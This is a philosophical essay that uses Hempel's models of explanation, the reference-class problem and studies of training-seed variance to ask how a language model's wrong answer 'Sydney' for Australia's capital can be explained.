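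Grimsley's *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* describes two experiments in which much larger changes made no difference to the output. Both changed attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each part of its input. Many researchers had treated these weights as a guide to which parts mattered. Jain and Wallace examined a network that scores film reviews from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). In one review, the attention weights highlighted the word "waste". When the researchers rearranged the weights to highlight "was" instead, the network gave the same score. Serrano and Smith deleted many of the highest attention weights, and the output again stayed the same. A full deduction of the original score would include every attention weight, but it would not show that many of them could have been different without changing the score.

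Unlike the spell, these irrelevant details are part of what the computer uses, and they might matter for a different question. But Hempel's model cannot separate the premises that made a difference from those that did not.

Another standard counterexample, which Railton discusses, involves a barometer. Whenever the barometer falls, the weather turns bad. The barometer is falling, so the weather will turn bad. This argument is a good forecast but a poor explanation, because falling air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the bad weather.

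Something can predict a language model's output without explaining it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Suppose an engineer runs an exact copy of the program a minute ahead of the original, with the same seed and the same order of addition. If the copy prints "Sydney", the original will print "Sydney" a minute later, but switching off the copy would not change the original's answer. A deduction from the weights avoids this problem because changing the weights or the random draw can change the word.

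Railton thinks that replacing the barometer with air pressure is still not enough. "Whenever the pressure falls, the weather turns bad" names the cause but doesn't explain how it produces bad weather. He wants an account of the mechanism, in more or less detail. The short deduction of "Sydney" has the same weakness, because it starts from the scores and doesn't show where they came from. The long deduction includes every multiplication between the question and the answer, but hardly anyone who read it would be less puzzled. Requiring a mechanism doesn't determine how detailed the account should be, and for a network the most detailed account is one of the least helpful. Researchers who look for circuits, the parts of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour, want a mechanism on a larger scale than individual multiplications.

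### Whether anyone can check the premises

Hempel's remaining condition is that the explanation must be true. Páez holds that nobody can know whether an explanation of a deep network's output meets this condition, because nobody has direct access to the hidden layers between input and output. He supports this with the identifiability problem, which is that many different settings of the weights perform equally well on the training data, and some compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. Páez concludes that nobody can verify which of the equivalent networks produced a given output.

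The identifiability problem limits what someone can infer about a network's weights from the data or the outputs. Someone who has the file of weights does not need to infer them, and can read from the file which of the equivalent networks is running. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers know a network's weights and design exactly, and can compute its output for any input.

Páez's argument is stronger for people outside the company that runs the model. They usually cannot see the weights, and the company may have no record of the seed or of what else was in the batch. Under Hempel's distinction between truth and evidence, a true deduction of the output may exist even if nobody can find its premises. Páez grants that a true description of the model exists, but he thinks humans can never obtain it. He argues that calling an output explainable is trivial if it only means that something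 produced it, and false if it means that someone can always give a true description of what did. He is right that nobody can give one when the records are missing. But the missing weights or records prevent this, not the depth of the network, and an engineer who has both can give the description.

Grimsley also thinks that complexity rules out an ordinary causal explanation. To find out what causes what, a researcher has to change one thing while holding the rest fixed, and Grimsley argues that a deep network has too many interconnected units for this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that researchers can intervene on a network at any point and as precisely as they like, and on this they are right. Changing one number inside a network and rerunning the forward pass is routine, and the attention experiments that Grimsley describes depend on such changes. Nobody can try every combination of changes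 or keep all the results in mind. People therefore cannot take in the pattern of dependence, and Grimsley infers that no one can establish it. The inference fails because a computer can work out any particular piece of the pattern on request.

### One pattern for many cases

Like Hempel, the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave an account of explanation that uses deduction. He held that science explains by unifying, which means deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws provide such a pattern. By filling in different masses, positions and velocities, one can derive the paths of planets, the flight of a cannonball and the tides. A pattern unifies more if it covers a wider range of facts, if few other patterns are needed, and if it is stringent, meaning that it strictly limits what may be filled in.

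In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts that complexity doesn't weaken an explanation on Hempel's model but argues that it does on Kitcher's. He concludes that the mammogram network is explainable in Hempel's sense but not in Kitcher's. Its pattern is stringent enough for Kitcher, since only numbers that correspond to pixels can fill its input. But it covers one narrow subject, the density of breast tissue, and it needs a huge number of premises, because Prasetya counts the weight of every connection as part of the pattern.

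Erasmus and Brunet (2022) give two replies in *Interpretability and Unification*. The first is that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, but it adds less to our understanding. But Kitcher's theory can exclude the hexed salt because "all salt dissolves" covers more cases with the same simple pattern. If less unifying derivations also count as explanations, then so does the one that cites the spell.

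Their better reply is that unification is a virtue of whole theories, so it is a mistake to look for it in the explanation of one output. Researchers use the same methods on many networks, and the ResNet-18 design used to read mammograms can also sort photographs into more than a thousand categories. If the weights are particular facts, as they have to be to answer Páez, then they fill gaps in the pattern, as masses do in Newton's, and don't count as part of it. The pattern is just the rules for computing the layers, which are short and cover every network of that design.

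It is also extremely permissive. Buijsman mentions theorems showing that neural networks with suitable weights can approximate a vast range of functions. With the right weights, the same short pattern would yield "Canberra" every time, or "Melbourne", or the wrong density for every mammogram. Newton's laws exclude most imaginable paths for a planet, whereas the rules for the layers exclude very little until someone supplies the weights. Almost everything distinctive about a network's behaviour therefore comes from the weights, which the deduction takes as given.

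### What the deduction leaves out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as deterministic functions, but they note that researchers seldom try to prove theorems about them. Researchers mostly run experiments to find out why a network generalises as it does, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle new cases.

On their account, a good explanation compresses what it explains. An equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over time, and can also predict where it will be next. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. A deduction from all the weights matches the network perfectly, but it compresses nothing because it repeats every step of the network's computation. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as saying that an explanation completely faithful to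 a model would be the model itself.

Repeating the computation for a single output explains why the program printed "Sydney" on this occasion, given the draw. Repeating it only up to the draw explains why "Sydney" had a probability of 0.15. Explanations in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense go no further than this, since they cover the network and not the decoder. Repeating the computation with a changed premise, such as a different wording of the question, shows what would have happened instead.

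But the deduction does not explain why the program made a mistake. Its premises do not include the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a deduction of the right answer would differ only in the draw. The deduction also does not explain why training produced weights that gave Sydney a probability of 0.15 rather than 0.01.

Suppose the same program also names Toronto as the capital of Canada and Istanbul as the capital of Turkey. Each mistake has its own complete deduction, which uses the same weights and rules but has different numbers at every layer. Someone who compared the three questions might suspect that the network favours a country's largest city, and predict that it would name São Paulo as the capital of Brazil. This one-sentence hypothesis could be false. Although the numbers in the file determine every score, a researcher would still have to test the hypothesis by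 trying the network on many more capitals or finding out what inside it favours large cities.

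## Explaining an output by showing that it was probable

The other answer to the question about "Sydney" was that the program prints it 15% of the time. Nobody could deduce from this figure which word appeared on the screen. Hempel thought an argument could explain an event without entailing it, but only if it made the event very likely, and 15% is far too low. Other philosophers disputed this standard, and whether probabilities can explain what a language model prints depends on which side was right.

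### Frequencies and single events

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1965) writes a simple statistical law as $p(G,F) = r$, which means that a process of kind $F$ has a result of kind $G$ with probability $r$. One of his examples is a slightly irregular die that lands on one with probability 0.15. Such a law describes what would happen over many trials, not only what has happened. A regular tetrahedron with numbered faces could therefore have a probability of 1/4 of landing on a given face even if it were destroyed before anyone tossed it.

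Hempel distinguishes two uses of statistical laws in explanation. One is deductive-statistical explanation, which deduces a statistical law from others. For example, a fair coin lands heads with a probability of 1/2, and separate tosses are independent. These two laws imply that the probability of heads after any run of heads is still 1/2, which explains why a gambler who has just seen such a run has no more reason than before to expect tails.

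The probability of 0.15 for "Sydney" can be explained this way. The statistical premise is that the draw $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Sydney's stretch of that range is 0.15 long, so $u$ has a 0.15 probability of falling in it.

An inductive-statistical explanation applies a statistical law to a particular case $i$:

$$\begin{array}{l} p(G,F) = r \\ i \text{ is } F \\ \hline\hline i \text{ is } G \end{array} \quad [r]$$

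The double line shows that the premises support the conclusion without entailing it, and the $r$ in brackets is the strength of that support. Suppose an urn holds 999 white balls and one black one, and someone draws a white ball. The probability of this was 0.999, so anyone who knew what was in the urn had good reason to expect it. For Hempel, to explain the draw is to give such a reason, so $r$ has to be fairly close to 1. He set no minimum, because any particular figure, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary.

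Hempel argued in 1962 that it is a mistake to write the conclusion as "it is almost certain that the ball is white". "Almost certain" describes how strongly premises support a statement, and the same statement can be almost certain given some premises and very unlikely given others.

A count of actual runs is also a particular fact that needs an inductive explanation, because the law does not entail any particular count. Suppose the program answers the question about Australia 1,000 times, with independent draws, and prints "Sydney" 150 times. The law gives a probability of over 99% that the count will fall between 120 and 180, so Hempel's model can explain why it fell in that range. But the probability of exactly 150 was only about 3.5%, so Hempel's model cannot explain why the count was 150.

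### Two true arguments for opposite conclusions

John Jones took penicillin for a streptococcus infection, and nearly all patients who do so recover. But a few strains of streptococcus resist penicillin, and patients with those strains seldom recover. If Jones had a resistant strain, we can construct two arguments of the same form from true premises. One makes it almost certain that he will recover, and the other that he will not. Hempel called this the ambiguity of statistical explanation. Deductive explanations cannot have this ambiguity, because true premises never entail contradictory conclusions.

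The decoder provides a similar pair of arguments. Among runs that ask for Australia's capital, the program prints "Canberra" with probability 0.80. Among those where $u$ lies between 0.79 and 0.96, it prints "Sydney" with probability 0.15/0.17, or about 0.88. The run with $u = 0.87$ belongs to both classes.

To choose between such arguments, Hempel at first borrowed the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's rule that inductive reasoning must take account of all the available evidence. Applied strictly, this rule makes every explanation trivial, because when people ask why something happened, their evidence already includes the fact that it did, and given that fact, its probability is 1.

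In 1965 Hempel proposed the requirement of maximal specificity instead. Let $K$ be the set of all statements that scientists accept at the time. Suppose that $K$ and the premises together imply that the case belongs to a narrower class $F_1$ within $F$. They must then also imply a value for the probability of $G$ in $F_1$, and that value must equal $r$. The only exception is for probabilities that follow from mathematics alone. For instance, $G$ has a probability of 1 among the cases of $F$ that turned out to be $G$, but this explains nothing. (Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, denied that the requirement was just a rough substitute for Carnap's rule, as he had once thought, and gave it a separate justification.)

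The requirement rules out at least one argument in each conflicting pair. If $K$ contains the premises of both, then according to $K$ Jones took penicillin and had a resistant strain. For both arguments to meet the requirement, recovery and non-recovery would each need a probability close to 1 among patients in both groups. This is impossible, because the two probabilities must add to 1.

Hempel illustrates the requirement with radon. Half of any sample decays in 3.82 days, so 10 milligrams should shrink to about 2.5 in 7.64 days. With so many atoms, the overwhelmingly probable result is that between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams will be left. An explanation of this result can leave out the temperature and pressure, because they don't affect the rate of decay. But if someone measured the sample an hour before the end and found 2.7 milligrams, the amount was then very unlikely to fall below 2.6 in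 time. If it did, the half-life and the starting amount would no longer be an acceptable explanation.

The sample would have contained 2.7 milligrams even if no one had measured it, but the original explanation becomes unacceptable only once someone measures the sample. Hempel accepted this consequence. He held that an inductive-statistical explanation is acceptable only relative to what scientists know, and that it therefore makes no sense to call one true. A deductive explanation can be true regardless of what anyone knows, because its premises still entail its conclusion when more is learned.

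The philosopher Alberto Coffa thought this admission undermined the whole model. When we accept a deductive explanation on good evidence, we have reason to think it is true. If no inductive explanation can be true, it is unclear what we have reason to think when we have good evidence for one.

Coffa's objection is especially strong for deterministic systems, where some further fact always settles the outcome. In Railton's example of mononucleosis, if an undiscovered condition protects the 1% of patients whose glands don't swell, the 99% probability explains a patient's swollen glands only until doctors discover that condition. With an ordinary random-number generator, the further fact is the draw $u$. When the program prints "Canberra", a user who doesn't know $u$ can explain the word by citing its probability of 0.80, if that is high enough, but an engineer who has logged $u$ cannot. The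 user's explanation depends on not knowing $u$, although that ignorance did not help produce the word.

### How high the probability has to be

Hempel's demand for a high probability has an odd result in genetics. Suppose two brown-eyed parents each carry one gene for brown eyes and one for blue. On the textbook simplification that a single gene determines eye colour, each of their children has a 0.75 probability of brown eyes and a 0.25 probability of blue. If 0.75 counts as high, Hempel's demand allows an explanation of one child's brown eyes but not of a brother's blue eyes, even though the same process produced both and biologists understand both equally well. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon concluded that the size of the probability does not matter. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) reports that examples like this led Hempel to drop his demand in 1977.

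Jeffrey also considers a fair coin that lands tails ten times in a row. This outcome is very unlikely, but he thinks that once we know the process is random and know its probabilities, we know everything there is to know about why it happened. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) likewise rejects Hempel's idea that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected.

Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, agrees with them that an explanation is not an argument meant to convince anyone that the event happened, since someone who has watched a coin land tails already knows that it did. But he thinks an explanation has to make the event probable. People ask why something happened when, as far as they know, it could have turned out otherwise. Citing a sufficient cause rules out that possibility by showing that the event had to happen. Citing a probability can only reduce the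 possibility, and a higher probability reduces it more.

He adds that nothing can explain an event if it would explain the event's absence equally well. Jeffrey's account fails this test, because he would describe the coin in the same way whatever the result, adding only whether the result was probable. Mellor's account passes if it requires a probability above one half, since an event and its absence cannot both be that probable.

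Mellor replies to the case of ten tails that several facts about the sequence could need explaining. The coin's fairness made it very likely that the tosses would not all land heads, so it explains that fact, but it does not explain why they all landed tails. He concludes that we may know everything relevant and still have no explanation.

The same reasoning applies to the decoder. A run that prints "Sydney" also does not print "Melbourne", and the probability of not printing "Melbourne" was 0.95. On Mellor's view, the probabilities explain why the program did not print "Melbourne" but not why it printed "Sydney". This seems right, since the same probabilities apply to the runs that print "Canberra".

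Michael Strevens argues that low probabilities can explain outcomes, but that high ones explain them better. His example comes from statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motions of their molecules. If someone removes a partition that confines a gas to one part of a box, the gas spreads through the whole box. The theory gives this an overwhelming probability, but it also gives a tiny probability to the gas staying where it was. If the size of the probability did not matter, the theory would explain the gas staying put just as well as it explains the gas spreading. Strevens thinks this cannot be right, because scientists valued the theory for making what they observe probable.

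Hayley Clatterbuck replies that biologists do not think less of Mendel's theory of inheritance because it gives blue eyes a probability of only 0.25. The theory is good because 0.25 is the correct figure. She concludes that correct probabilities explain equally well, whether high or low.

Woodward (2025) argues in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* that both arguments wrongly assume that evidence supports a theory because the theory explains it. Statisticians can test whether a coin is fair without asking whether its fairness explains any particular toss. Physicists can likewise prefer statistical mechanics because gases spread as often as it predicts. On this view, neither the gas example nor the blue-eyes example settles whether a probability explains a single outcome.

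Woodward also tries to show that Strevens's position leads to absurd results. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. Each of the six heads would be more likely if the coin's probability of heads were 0.9 than if it were 0.5. If better explanations deserve more belief, we should apparently conclude that the coin is heavily biased. This is unfair to Strevens, who could also count the four tails, which make the whole sequence about 18 times as likely with a probability of 0.5 as with 0.9. Woodward's better point is that comparing probabilities in this way is ordinary statistical testing, which doesn't need a theory of explanation.

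Woodward holds that theories explain the probabilities of outcomes, but that even a high probability never explains why a single outcome occurred. He thinks an explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the event, and a radium atom that decayed might still have decayed if its probability of decaying had been different. He also doubts that anyone can change a probability directly, as opposed to changing something it depends on.

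Woodward's argument still applies to someone who cites only the 15%, even though a decoder's probabilities are numbers in a computer's memory that an engineer can overwrite. If the engineer had raised Canberra's probability to 0.90, a draw of 0.87 would have produced "Canberra" instead of "Sydney". We can be sure of this only because $u$ is still 0.87. The probabilities made a difference only in combination with the draw, and an explanation that cites both is a deduction.

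For deterministic processes, Gijsbers offers a way to keep what is right in both Jeffrey's view and Mellor's. He replaces the probability with the premise that some unspecified factor, together with the known conditions, determined the result. For example, one child has blue eyes because unknown factors led both parents to pass on the gene for blue, and the other has brown eyes because this did not happen. The two explanations are equally good, as Jeffrey wanted, and they differ in one premise, so they pass Mellor's test.

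In the decoder's case, the premise would be that $u$ fell somewhere in Sydney's stretch, which a user can infer from the output word without seeing $u$. Hempel calls such explanations self-evidencing and gives an example from astronomy. The elements in a star's atmosphere explain the dark lines in its light, even if the lines are the only evidence that the elements are there. The explanation is not circular, because the lines are evidence for a premise and not a premise themselves. But an astronomer who infers that hydrogen is present learns something new about the star, while a user who infers that the draw fell in Sydney's stretch learns little more than that the decoder picked "Sydney".

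### From single words to whole answers

Hempel's original model therefore never gives an inductive explanation of the answer "Sydney" in the example. Without $u$, the premises give the word a probability of 0.15, so they support the conclusion that the program will print something else. Adding $u$ to the premises raises the probability to 1 and makes the argument a deduction. The requirement of maximal specificity means that anyone who knows $u$ has to include it.

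The model does better with likely words, but it has trouble with whole answers even when every word in them was likely. Suppose an answer is 100 words long, and each word had a probability of 0.9 given the words before it. The probability of that exact answer was

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027,$$

or about 1 in 38,000. Someone who insists on a high probability can only explain something broader, such as why the answer named Canberra in one wording or another.

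Hempel discusses a similar gap in Sigmund Freud's account of a slip of his own pen. Freud had written "Thursday, October 20th" under a date in September. A patient was due to arrive on October 20th, and he explained the slip as expressing a wish that she were already there. Even if such wishes always shape people's slips, this shows only that the slip would express the wish in some way, not that Freud would write that particular date. Hempel calls this a partial explanation. Showing that a model was very likely to name Canberra likewise only partly explains the exact sentence it printed.

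### Why a classifier is accurate

To illustrate Hempel's inductive model, Erasmus and colleagues explain a patient's breast cancer by a mutation in the gene BRCA1 that makes the disease more likely. But they require only that the explanation raise the probability of the cancer, whereas Hempel required that it make the cancer highly probable. Mellor points out that these requirements are different. Smoking greatly raises the probability of lung cancer but does not make it probable, since most smokers die of something else.

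Erasmus and colleagues use the inductive model to explain how often the mammogram network agrees with experts, citing its training procedure and data. Hempel's schema also requires a statistical law connecting the training to the agreement, and it is not obvious what that law would be.

It may be a law that this network agrees with experts in 77% of cases. Given this law, it was about 97% probable that the network would agree with them on between 76% and 78% of its more than 8,000 test images. This calculation treats the images as independent, which may not be quite right, since some women had more than one mammogram. The law explains only why the test result was close to the network's general rate. It does not explain the rate itself, and training is not part of it. It may not even hold for mammograms in general, since agreement was 90% in later use at the hospital.

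A law that did mention training would be about many networks. For example, it might be that networks of this design, trained this way on similar data, usually agree with experts at about the same rate. Researchers would have to train the network repeatedly with different seeds to establish such a law, but the published rates describe only one trained network. We can't assume that the other networks would give similar results. In the copying experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, some of the smaller networks learned the task, while others of the same size that differed only in their seed never did.

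Some theorems about machine learning put a limit on how much worse a network is likely to do on new cases than on its training data. These theorems cannot provide the law by themselves, because Hempel did not allow theorems of probability alone to explain empirical facts. They also need an empirical premise, usually that the new cases and the training data were drawn at random from the same source. The difference between the test and hospital figures is a reason to check this premise before relying on it.

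Training and data may therefore explain the network's accuracy, as Erasmus and colleagues claim, but only together with a law that we cannot establish from one trained network.

### A parallel with the history of explainable AI

Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, argue that research on explaining AI systems has followed the same path as philosophy, moving gradually from deductive to statistical explanations and from deterministic to probabilistic ideas of causation. Their early example from AI is MYCIN, which applied explicit rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs and could answer questions about its reasoning. The later methods they list include LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple linear one, and SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the features of the input.

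Mattioli and colleagues are right that explanations of AI systems used to follow explicit rules and now often rely on approximations, but this change does not match Hempel's distinction between deductive and statistical explanation. An inductive-statistical explanation uses a statistical law to give an event a probability. LIME's linear model is an approximate description of how the output depends on the input, and it need not contain any statistical law. Hempel also regarded deductive and statistical explanation as separate kinds, each complete in its own way, rather than replacing one with the other. Deductive methods are still used in AI, and Mattioli and colleagues describe growing interest in formal methods, including one that looks for a smallest set of facts about an input that guarantees the model's answer.

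The two fields also had different reasons for turning to statistics. Hempel notes that physicists came to accept statistical laws as basic laws of nature, as in quantum theory. AI researchers turned to statistics because a trained network, such as an image classifier, has far too many weights for anyone to follow its calculations, even though it can be as deterministic as a program that follows explicit rules. A closer parallel is the nineteenth-century study of gases. Many scientists then believed that every molecule obeyed strict laws, and thought they needed statistics only because nobody could measure all the molecules or do the calculations.

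## What it means to belong to a statistical population

The program printed "Sydney" once. The claim that it does so 15% of the time is about a class of runs. This run also belongs to many other classes, such as runs of language models, answers to questions about capitals, and perhaps answers to people in a hurry. The frequency of wrong answers is different in nearly every class, and nothing about the run determines which class is the right one to use.

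### The reference-class problem

In 1876, the English logician John Venn asked how probable it is that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, will live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty survive at one rate and consumptives at another, and Smith is both. Venn observed that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem. A reference class is the class in which someone counts a frequency to assign a probability to a single case, and Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

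A narrower class doesn't always give a better figure, though. Suppose the program answers questions about 200 capitals and gets 10% of them wrong. In 160 of the countries the capital is also the largest city, and there it is wrong 2% of the time. In the other 40 it is wrong 42% of the time, which gives the overall rate:

$$\frac{160 \times 0.02 + 40 \times 0.42}{200} = 0.10$$

Australia is one of the 40, but the program gets it wrong only 20% of the time (15% "Sydney" and 5% "Melbourne"). Moving from all capitals to the narrower class raises the error rate from 10% to 42%, which is further from Australia's 20%. Narrowing the class again to runs on this one question gives 20%, and narrowing it further to runs with a draw of 0.87 gives 100%. Reichenbach's advice therefore makes the answer depend on which classes we happen to have statistics for. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity and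 Salmon's idea of a homogeneous class, which no further relevant factor divides, are attempts to find a better place to stop narrowing.

Venn and Reichenbach both took probabilities to be frequencies, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that interpreting them differently doesn't solve the problem. If a probability is a share of equally possible cases, someone has to choose which cases to count. If it measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, someone has to choose the evidence. If it is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, someone has to say which features of the set-up must stay the same from trial to trial. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can avoid the problem by putting almost no limits on what anyone may believe, but Hájek objects that it is then unclear why such probabilities should guide anyone.

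He concludes that the basic notion is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. "The probability that Smith survives" is incomplete, like "the distance to London". The different figures for Smith don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different things, but an insurer still has to decide which one to use.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish the problem for one individual from the problem of predicting for many. They argue that purely statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for many individuals but cannot solve it for one. For example, if two forecasters disagree about thousands of patients' chances of survival, the patients' outcomes will show that at least one forecaster is wrong on average. If they disagree only about Smith, both forecasts will be compatible with whether Smith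 lives or dies.

### Description, sampling and set-up

Part of the trouble comes from the word "belong", which covers at least three different relations between a case and a population.

A case may belong to a population simply by fitting its description. The question about Australia is about a capital, so it belongs to the class of questions about capitals. We can infer almost nothing from this and the 10% about how the program will do on that question. People probably ask more often about capitals they are unsure of, and those may be the ones the program gets wrong.

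Someone may also have drawn the case at random from the population. Suppose a quizmaster writes the names of the 200 countries on cards, shuffles them and takes one. Before anyone looks at the card, the probability that the program will get it wrong is 10%, and the shuffling justifies this figure. Once someone reads "Australia" on the card, the figure to use is 20%. Random sampling therefore supports a conclusion about a single case only while all anyone knows about the case is that it came from the pack. Its main use is to support conclusions about a population from a sample. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, stress how much random sampling requires. Each draw must be independent of the others, and every member of the population must have the same chance at each draw. They remark that one would first need a census to sample the population of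 the United States in this strict sense.

Finally, the same set-up may have produced both the case and the rest of the population. The program generates each answer about Australia from the same weights, the same question and a new draw, rather than picking it from an existing list. The 15% applies to every such run, even if there is only ever one, because Sydney's stretch takes up 0.15 of the line each time. Of the three relations, only this one gives an identified case its own probability. But with an ordinary random number generator, the 15% is reasonable only for someone who doesn't know the seed.

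A run can fit a description without coming from the usual set-up. Suppose an engineer sets $u$ to 0.87 by hand to test the display. The run still fits the description "an answer to the question about Australia", but the 15% does not apply to it because the usual set-up did not produce it.

### Populations that exist only on paper

The population of all runs that the program could make on this question is infinite, and most of those runs will never happen. Statisticians have worked with such populations for a century. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, held that the purpose of statistics is to replace a mass of data with a few numbers that contain the relevant information. To do this, the statistician imagines an infinite population and treats the data as a random sample from it. For example, saying that a die has a one-sixth probability of showing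 a five means that exactly one-sixth of an infinite number of throws would be fives if the die always stayed in its original condition. This can be true even though a real die would wear out, because the statement is about the imagined throws.

Fisher thought it was harmless to treat data as a sample from a hypothetical population. He argued that any set of independent measurements is a random sample from all the numbers that the same causal conditions would produce. The practical statistician only has to keep asking, "Of what population is this a random sample?" In a later paper, *Theory of statistical estimation*, he conceded that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population needed a more precise logical specification, though he had no doubt that it was useful.

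Berk and Freedman think that appealing to an imaginary population does a good deal of harm. Researchers often define it as whatever population the data are a random sample of, which is circular. Suppose a researcher finds out how many women in a shelter for victims of domestic violence want restraining orders. The figure can help the staff plan for those women. To generalise, the researcher might treat them as a random sample of everyone who stayed in the area's shelters that year. That population is real, but the sampling is imaginary. The women may not resemble a random sample, because violence at home varies with the season and staff who have had trouble with one resident may turn away similar women later. Or the researcher might imagine all the residents whom the same social processes could have produced, which makes both the population and the sampling imaginary. Berk and Freedman ask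 anyone who does this to say what the processes are, how they work, and why they would produce the equivalent of a random sample. They doubt that anyone could do so for the shelter.

They also show that small failures of independence matter. In their example, a probation officer reports people for breaking the rules. The officer reports a person with probability 0.5 if the previous person was reported, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. If 17 of 100 people are reported, the usual formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 5.8. If the officer instead compares each person with one of the previous four, chosen at random, the correct figure is 6.2, and the dependence is so spread out that a researcher would be unlikely to notice it.

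The decoder passes Berk and Freedman's test much more easily than the shelter does. Its code specifies the process, and the generator is designed to make successive draws behave as if they were independent. The decoder can still fail the test if someone collects the runs carelessly. A person who asks for Australia's capital ten times in one conversation, rather than in ten separate ones, gets dependent answers, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next.

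Fisher's formula also does not solve the reference-class problem, because someone still has to choose which causal conditions to hold fixed. For a language model, one can hold the weights fixed and vary the draw, or hold the training procedure fixed and vary the weights.

### Four frequencies for one answer

The table gives four frequencies that might come up in a discussion of "Sydney". All the figures are invented. A network "favours" a city if it gives that city a higher probability than any other.

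| What stays the same | What varies | Frequency | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and question | The draw | 15% of runs print "Sydney" | How often does this program make this mistake? |
| Weights | The capital asked about, and the draw | 10% of answers are wrong | How reliable is the program on capitals? |
| Training procedure and text | The seed for training | 40% of networks favour Sydney | How far does what a network learns about Australia depend on the seed? |
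| Weights, question and a draw between 0.80 and 0.95 | The exact draw | 100% of runs print "Sydney" | Could this run have gone differently with a slightly different draw? |

A teacher who wants to know how many mistakes to expect in a quiz on all 200 capitals needs the 10% error rate. That rate would mislead a travel agent whose customers only ask about Australia.

The 40% is the easiest to misuse, because it counts networks and not answers. The network in the example favours Canberra, so it is one of the other 60%. To get from networks to answers, one also needs to know how often each sort prints "Sydney". If those that favour it print it 70% of the time on average, and the rest 15%, then the probability that a newly trained network's first answer will be "Sydney" is

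$$0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.37.$$

A company that has not yet trained its network could use the 37% figure. Once training is over and someone has computed the probabilities for the question, 15% replaces it. Both figures are correct because they describe different set-ups, the first including training and the second starting after it.

The 40% figure therefore can't explain why a network without a preference for Sydney printed "Sydney" on this occasion. It concerns a different question, and may help to show that confusing Sydney with the capital is a common fault in networks of this type.

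### Training the same network many times

To replace the invented 40% with a real figure, researchers would have to train the same network many times. The largest public collection of such runs for language models of this type is probably *PolyPythias*, which has 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights and biases. Networks of the same size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the ten runs at the largest size. Their prediction error suddenly rose sharply during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average.

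However, networks with similar scores often gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two networks agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5 between networks with different seeds. For questions with four equally popular options, where chance alone gives 25% agreement, this means they gave the same answer about 62% of the time. A network's answer to a particular question is therefore a poor guide to how the others will answer it, even though its accuracy is a fair guide to theirs.

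In other experiments too, the spread depends heavily on what the researchers measure. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained a network with 300 million weights and biases five times with different starting weights, five times with the text in different orders, and five times with both changed. The standard deviations of the final prediction error were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082. If the variances from the two sources added up, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation, so it may not matter much which of these populations one means.

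Test scores can vary far more than prediction error does. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes networks of 1.3 billion weights and biases trained from eight seeds. Their accuracy on several standard tests varied greatly, even when the training text came in the same order each time. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports an experiment on whether an extra first round of training on artificial data helps networks of 3 billion weights and biases. With three seeds, the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a team that had trained with only one seed could have reported either. For every category of practical task, however, the effect had the same direction with all three seeds.

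An average over seeds can also match none of the individual networks. Zhao and colleagues made 80 partly scrambled copies of a language model with about half a billion weights and biases, and retrained each on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some networks scored close to 0% on a multiple-choice exam because they never learned to reply with one of the options. Others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing, so the average fell between the two groups. With a model three times as large and the same mixture, all 80 networks scored at roughly the level of guessing or better.

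These populations are small or artificial, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Baherwani and colleagues found that all ten of their networks with 160 million parameters learned to copy a string. But if only 74% of seeds led to success, ten out of ten would happen about one time in twenty. For the largest models, hardly anyone can afford even ten runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how much the score varies among the last few saved copies of a single run instead. This is cheap, but it changes the population. These copies share their starting weights and nearly all of their training, so if the run had ended up in the lower-scoring of two groups, all of the copies would probably be in that group.

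### Trained once, then selected

Suppose a company trains its network once, with a seed that nobody chose for its results, and releases whatever comes out. The released network is a random member of the population of networks that the same set-up would have produced with different seeds. It is a sample of one, so it can't show how much the others would differ.

If the company selects among runs, the set-up is no longer the same. Take the invented case in which 40% of networks favour Sydney. Suppose the company trains five and releases one that favours Canberra if it has one. The released network will favour Sydney only if all five do:

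$$0.4^5 \approx 0.01$$

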